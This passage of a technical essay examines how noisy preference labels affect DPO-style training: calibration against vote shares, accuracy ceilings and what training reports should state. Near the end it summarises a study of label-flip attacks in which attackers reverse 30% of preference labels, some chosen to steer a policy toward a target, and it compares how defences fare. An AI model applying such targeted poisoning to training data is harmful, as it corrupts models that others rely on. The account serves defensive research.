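The judges' measured choices are inconsistent with a margin of 1. At the fitted gap, the tie model behind that margin implies that 82% of judges would choose answer 1, 3% would choose answer 2 and 15% would declare a tie, but in this project 16% choose answer 2.

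### If half the pairs are hard

A mix of easy and hard pairs can produce the same agreement rate. Suppose 97% of judges choose the better answer on half the pairs and 60% do on the other half. Two judges then agree on 94% of the easy pairs and 52% of the hard ones, which again averages 73%.

| Loss | Fitted on easy pairs (97%) | Fitted on hard pairs (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
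| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | no finite optimum | 0.625 |
| DPO with a margin of 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.16 | no finite optimum | 0.65 |

The conclusion about rDPO with ε = 0.1 changes most. That setting was plausible when all pairs were equally difficult, but now it has no finite optimum on the easy half of the data. Judges reverse at most 3% of labels on those pairs, so a finite optimum requires ε below 0.03. The conclusion about ε = 0.16 also changes, because on hard pairs it now produces mild overconfidence instead of certainty.

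When pairs vary in difficulty, only the conclusion about DPO stays the same. Smoothing narrowed the gap by about a quarter when all pairs were equally difficult, but now it narrows the gap by 44% on easy pairs and 20% on hard ones. It therefore discounts judges most on the easy pairs, where they are most reliable. The margin widens the gap by 28% on easy pairs and 81% on hard ones, so it adds the most confidence to the least reliable judgments.

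Four labels per pair help to tell the two situations apart. Votes would split two against two on about 11% of pairs if all pairs were equally difficult, and on about 18% in this mixture. Stated preference strength also helps. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* found that in HelpSteer3, a hidden judge agreed with the others 3.65 percentage points more often (interval 3.0 to 4.3) when they had stated strong preferences than when they had stated weak ones, so difficulty in that dataset varies. The comparison can't show whether strong preferences reflect larger differences in reward or less noise.

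### Settings that act together

Smoothing lowers the model's confidence and a margin raises it, so the two can offset each other. On a pair with a vote share of 0.84, the model fits 0.77 with smoothing of 0.1 alone, 0.92 with a margin of 1 alone, and 0.88 with both. If the margin is reduced to about 0.58, the combination fits 0.84 exactly, although the measurement supports neither setting. On the mixed data, these settings fit 0.92 instead of 0.97 on easy pairs and 0.62 instead of 0.60 on hard pairs, errors that a check on average confidence would miss.

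rDPO and a small β make each other's effects larger. Moving the fitted probability from 0.84 to 0.925 multiplies the predicted odds by 2.35, and training raises that factor to the power 1/β. With β at 0.1, rDPO multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 5,100 more than DPO does. With β at 0.05, the extra factor is 26 million.

When a pair has no finite optimum, how wide the gap grows depends on the training run. The slope of the rDPO loss on a single label never falls below βε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125β when ε is 0.1. Kruzhilov estimated that training in his runs stopped making progress once the slope fell below about 0.0006. With that threshold and ε at 0.1, rDPO would keep widening the gap at any β above about 0.005.

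Filtering changes the right value of ε. If judges err on 16% of labels and the project keeps only pairs on which two judges agree, the error rate among the remaining labels is about 3.5%. Leaving ε at 0.16 would correct for errors that the filter has already removed. Smoothing vote-share targets is a similar mistake, because the targets already reflect disagreement between judges.

### Signs of too much or too little trust

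| Check | Too much trust in judges | Too little trust | Other causes of the same signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted probability against vote share | Predictions are more extreme than the votes | Predictions are closer to 50% than the votes | Long training or early stopping; test judges unlike the training judges |
| Accuracy on held-out labels | Accuracy peaks and then falls while training accuracy keeps rising | Accuracy stays far below the ceiling on both sets | Leaked or filtered test pairs; a weak model; unfamiliar prompts |
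| Confidence on split pairs | Confidence is as high as on pairs where judges agree | Confidence is near 50% even where judges agree | A bias towards length or format; unstable predictions |
| Sweep of a setting | Match with votes improves as smoothing rises | Match with votes improves as smoothing falls | Changes in learning speed; random seeds |

None of these signs alone justifies changing a setting. For example, if the model made several passes over data with only one label per comparison, overconfident predictions are a reason to try a shorter run first.

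### Comparing predictions with votes

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose that a group of reward models should be pairwise calibrated, meaning that for every pair of answers, the share of models that score one answer higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. The equivalent test for a single Bradley-Terry model compares its predicted probability with the vote share q. For a DPO model, the predicted probability is σ(βΔ), with the β used in training.

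Few datasets have enough votes for this. Among the study's human-labeled datasets, MultiPref averages 4.0 annotators per pair, HelpSteer2 3.5 and a set of Reddit summaries 7.6. Halpern and colleagues prove that with n votes per pair, even a perfect model has an average squared error of q(1 − q)/n, because the observed vote share varies by chance. When q, the true share, is 0.84 and there are four votes, that error is 0.034. The true squared error of cDPO in the audit is 0.005, so sampling noise would hide it. Subtracting q̂(1 − q̂)/(n − 1) from each pair's squared error, where q̂ is the observed share, removes this noise on average.

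The same study found that groups of two to four reward models matched votes better than the best possible single reward. But it treated the single reward as always picking the majority's answer. A Bradley-Terry model instead predicts a probability, which can match a vote share of 0.84 exactly, so the result is not evidence that a single reward must be badly calibrated.

A fitted slope shows the direction of a calibration error more clearly than an average squared error does. *WildReward* (2026) converts the difference between two scores into a confidence of σ(a × difference + b), using half the data to fit a and b and the other half to test the fit. If the reward model is already calibrated, the slope a is 1. In the audit with equal difficulty, a would be 1.36 for cDPO, which is too cautious, 0.66 for rDPO with ε at 0.1, and 0.67 for the margin. A project should report a, because the fit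 corrects the error that the audit is meant to detect.

A single slope can still hide opposite problems on easy and hard pairs, so it is worth fitting a separate slope for each group. Using some of the judges to sort the pairs by difficulty and fitting the slopes to the other judges' votes avoids circularity.

Simulation is another way to allow for small panels. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) had ten people compare 24 pairs of charts, choosing one chart from each pair or declaring the two equal. They then simulated a perfectly calibrated predictor that also voted ten times per pair. The predictor was more certain than the panel on 11 pairs on average, and on no more than 15 in nearly all simulations. Four frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 Chat, were more certain than the panel on 21 to 24 pairs.

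A fifth model, Phi-4 Multimodal, was more certain on 15 pairs, within the range expected of a calibrated predictor. But in 57% of its responses it misidentified the type of chart or failed to name one. Bakshi and colleagues attribute its apparent calibration to instability. A model that often guesses can appear appropriately uncertain, so this check needs to be paired with a check of accuracy.

These results are also a reason not to fill in missing human votes with a language model's. Because most datasets have too few judges per pair, *Judging with Confidence* (2025) used ten labels from Gemini 2.5 Flash for each of 5,000 prompts. Such labels can show whether a model reproduces Gemini's distribution of answers, but people may be much more divided.

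### Accuracy and its ceiling

When a model is tested against one judge's label per pair, the best accuracy it can achieve is the average share of judges who choose the more popular answer. At 73% agreement, this ceiling is 84% if all pairs are equally difficult, 78.5% in the mixture of easy and hard pairs, and 73% if every pair is either unanimous or a coin toss. A held-out accuracy of 80% is therefore below the ceiling in the first case but above it in the other two. An accuracy clearly above 84% suggests that test pairs leaked into training or that someone removed disputed pairs from the test set.

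Accuracy is a poor measure of a model's confidence. All five losses in the audit favour the same answer in each pair, so with enough data, models trained with any of them would reach 84% accuracy.

*TripScore* (2025), a study of travel planning, shows how to correct a model's accuracy for errors by the judges. Human annotators chose among three verdicts and agreed with each other 71.7% of the time. If each annotator gives the correct verdict with probability r and otherwise picks one of the other two at random, agreement is r² + (1 − r)²/2, so r is about 0.84. The model agreed with annotators 60.3% of the time. Under the same assumptions, it was correct 68.9% of the time, or 82% as often as an annotator.

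The researchers checked the assumptions by predicting how often three annotators would all agree. The formula gives 59.2%, and they observed 59.0%. With only two possible verdicts, pairwise agreement alone determines how often three annotators are unanimous, so this check would always succeed.

The ceiling on a model's accuracy is different when it is scored against a majority vote instead of single labels. If 84% of judges prefer an answer, a majority of five will choose it 97% of the time, so a model can legitimately score above 84%, which is the ceiling for single labels.

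An accuracy ceiling comes out too high if the vote of the judge being tested also counts towards the majority. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset in which five professional designers compared AI-generated images, gives a ceiling of 74.1% and describes it as one designer's accuracy against the majority of the other four. However, its formula calculates the share of all five designers who chose the winning image, so it includes the tested designer's own vote. For a 3–2 split, the formula gives 60%. When each designer is compared with only the other four, the three who chose the winner each face a tie, and the two who didn't each face a majority against them. If a tie counts as half right, the true figure for such pairs is 30%, and the overall ceiling is about 60%.

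The dataset's own model matched the majority on 61% of pairs. *TASTE* places that 13 points below a single designer, but by the corrected figure the model is roughly level with a single designer.

*TASTE* gives a second ceiling of 76.7%, which assumes perfect accuracy on clear majorities and chance on 3–2 splits, and it calls any accuracy above 78% suspect. Its advice to report accuracy separately for 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 pairs is sound, but 78% isn't a strict limit. If 60% of all designers prefer one answer, a 3–2 majority favours that answer 60% of the time, so a good model can do better than chance on these splits.

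*The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) reports that listeners comparing clips from commercial speech systems agreed with the majority 76.4% of the time on pairs with a clear majority. But when the 15 listeners for each pair were split into two random groups, the groups' majorities agreed only 53% of the time.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids the circularity by estimating the ceiling from half the annotators and scoring the model against the other half. If the model beats the ceiling by more than sampling error can explain, the paper treats the result as a sign of a problem rather than superhuman performance. The ceiling may be too low, test labels may have leaked, or the ceiling and the model's score may have been calculated using different procedures.

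### Split pairs and sweeps

On pairs where half the judges choose each answer, a well-calibrated model should predict about 50%. Zhang and colleagues found that the reward models they tested had score gaps between the two answers that were no smaller on contested pairs than on agreed ones. Model scores also match human ratings less closely where people disagree. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares the two on 500 instances, then on the 65% of those instances with the most disagreement. The correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.27 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 0.25 to 0.11 for a large reward model. Part of the fall is unavoidable, because an average of conflicting ratings is harder to predict.

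High confidence on split pairs can come from the loss or from a bias that many judges share. If the model nearly always favours the longer answer, it may have learned such a bias. Comparing answers of similar length helps to separate the two causes. A project should also use one group of judges to identify the split pairs and another to measure the vote share, since a 2–2 split among four judges may be chance.

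As β varies, DPO's predicted probability should stay near the vote share, and Δ should change in inverse proportion to β. For a share of 0.84, Δ should be about 8 when β is 0.2, 17 when β is 0.1 and 33 when β is 0.05. If Δ barely changes, the learning rate or the number of steps is probably limiting Δ. If the predicted probability keeps rising as training continues, the model is probably memorising labels.

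A sweep of ε should measure the slope a as well as a benchmark score. Suppose the slope is 1 with no smoothing and 1.3 with ε at 0.1, but the benchmark score is higher at 0.1. Smoothing may then be helping for a reason other than label errors, such as keeping the model closer to the reference model, so the higher score is not evidence that a tenth of the labels are wrong.

### Experiments with the wrong model of judges

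In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether a small error in a model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Their learner finds the reward that makes a person's observed actions most probable under an assumed model of behaviour. They measured that model's error as its KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour.

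In the worst case, a small error in the assumed model of a person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong and colleagues prove this for actions that form a continuous range. For any dataset, they can construct a hypothetical person who differs from the assumed model by as little as they like, but whose inferred reward has a squared error greater than half the largest possible squared distance between two rewards. The construction is contrived, because the person's behaviour departs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset.

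The more optimistic theorem assumes that the log-probability of every action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, so it curves downward everywhere by at least c. The average squared error in the reward is then at most 2/c times the KL divergence between the person's actual behavior and the model of it, so improving the model lowers the limit on that error.

The researchers tested this in gridworlds and a spacecraft-landing game. The simulated people overestimated their control, cared too much about immediate rewards or were still learning the task. The researchers also recorded ten real players, trained a program to imitate them and gradually made the learner's assumed model of human behavior more like that program. The error in the learned reward shrank as the assumed model improved, and no small error in the model led to a disastrous reward.

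The evidence only partly applies to preference pairs. A judge who sometimes presses the wrong key violates the concavity assumption, because the probability of choosing an answer never falls below ε, however bad the answer is. These errors also distort large reward gaps more than small ones. If judges reverse 5% of labels and the loss does not correct for this, a true reward gap of 0.85 shrinks to 0.75, and a gap of 4.6 shrinks to 2.8.

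*Human irrationality* adds that a learner that assumes the right type of error but the wrong amount often does much better than one that assumes random noise. Identifying whether judges make slips, miss small differences or have different tastes may therefore matter more than setting ε precisely.

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) supports the same conclusion. Yang, Xu and Lai reversed 30% of 160,000 preference labels in three ways. They trained a simple policy on fixed text features, rather than a full language model, and measured its KL divergence from the policy that DPO learned from the original labels, where lower is better.

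| Loss | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect on training | Flips chosen to reach an attacker's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.3 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Removing the 30% of pairs whose flips would matter most | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |

rDPO had the correct flip rate in every column. It did best with random flips, but with targeted flips its error was nearly four times DPO's. Ordinary judges aren't attackers, but their shared mistakes, such as preferring long answers, aren't random flips either. A correct ε is therefore no guarantee that rDPO will help.

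Yang and colleagues then tested the effect of assuming the wrong number of flips. They took 6,000 pairs from each of three datasets, reversed 20% of the labels with the targeted attack, and trained with assumed flip rates from 0% to 32%. With simple removal, results generally got worse as the assumed rate rose. On Stanford Human Preferences, the divergence rose from 0.074 at 0% to 0.089 at 32%. With an added penalty for moving away from the starting point, it fell from 0.039 to 0.036. Most of the benefit therefore came from the penalty, which helped even when the assumed rate was 0%.

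They also chose the assumed rate of label errors by its score on 500 validation pairs. The best-scoring rate was 0% in 16 of 18 cases without the penalty and 32% in 15 of 18 with it. The true rate was 20% throughout, so using the best-scoring rate to estimate label errors would usually have given too low a figure without the penalty and too high a figure with it. The selection also used a policy trained on clean labels, which a real project doesn't have.

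Overestimating the flip rate also made results worse. On clean labels, assuming that 30% were wrong and removing that share of pairs produced a divergence of 0.018, compared with zero for DPO. Reducing the weight of those pairs instead produced a divergence of 0.007.

In the third study, DPO exaggerated real differences between people. In *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) used tweets that six annotators had each labelled as sexist or not. They grouped 348 English-language annotators by how they labelled and trained a language model to imitate each group. The strictest group called 63.5% of tweets sexist and the most lenient 21.5%.

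After ordinary training on labelled examples, the two corresponding models came close, at 64.6% and 21.4%. The researchers then applied DPO to tweets on which the groups disagreed, using each group's majority label as the preferred answer. With β at 0.1, the rates moved to 95.3% and 1.5%, and the three models disagreed on 93.9% of test tweets, up from 45.0% before DPO. Raising β to 0.3 and 0.5 reduced the disagreement to 79.2% and 72.5%, still far above the level before DPO.

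Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training objective, not to β. The form of the labels supports this, because each model was trained on one hard label per tweet, even when its group was divided, and DPO has no finite optimum on such labels at any β. In many cases the group's majority was a single annotator. The training pairs also came only from disputed tweets, so each model learned mainly how its group differed from the others. Adding pairs on which all groups agreed reduced disagreement to 34.5% and brought the two rates back to 55.0% and 22.8%. The researchers didn't try label smoothing or a β above 0.5, so other settings might have reduced the damage further.

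Combined accuracy did little to reveal the problem. With β at 0.1, the majority vote of the three models still matched the annotators' majority on 86.6% of tweets, down from 89.6% before DPO. In a Spanish version with the same base model, the DPO models had the best combined score of any method, although two of the three gave almost the same answer to every tweet.

### What a training report should state

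A reader who wants to repeat the audit needs the following information.

- **Judges and pairs.** Who labelled the data, what question they answered, how the project chose the pairs, and how many labels each pair received. If the labels came from a language model, the report should give its name and the prompt.
- **Agreement.** The number of pairs with labels from two judges, the agreement rate with and without ties, and its interval, all from before any filtering. The report should also say how often judges repeated their own choices, and how often they erred on pairs with an obvious winner.
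- **Filtering.** Which pairs the project removed, how many, and the agreement rate among those that remain.
- **The loss.** The full formula, the library version, the values of ε, β, λ and m, and the loss on one label at a stated value of βΔ, so that a reader can check the code.
- **The training run.** The optimizer, learning rate, batch size, number of passes over the data and random seeds, since these determine how far the model moves when the loss has no finite optimum.
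- **How the project chose each setting.** Whether it came from a measurement, a library default or a benchmark search. For a search, the report should list every value tried and its result.
- **Results.** The slope a with its interval and the number of votes per pair, separately for clear and split pairs, and held-out accuracy beside a ceiling from different judges.

The most useful addition is the raw data from the agreement study, with one row for each judgment and an anonymous code for each judge. A reader can use it to recompute the agreement rate, test whether difficulty varies and fill in the audit table for a different loss.
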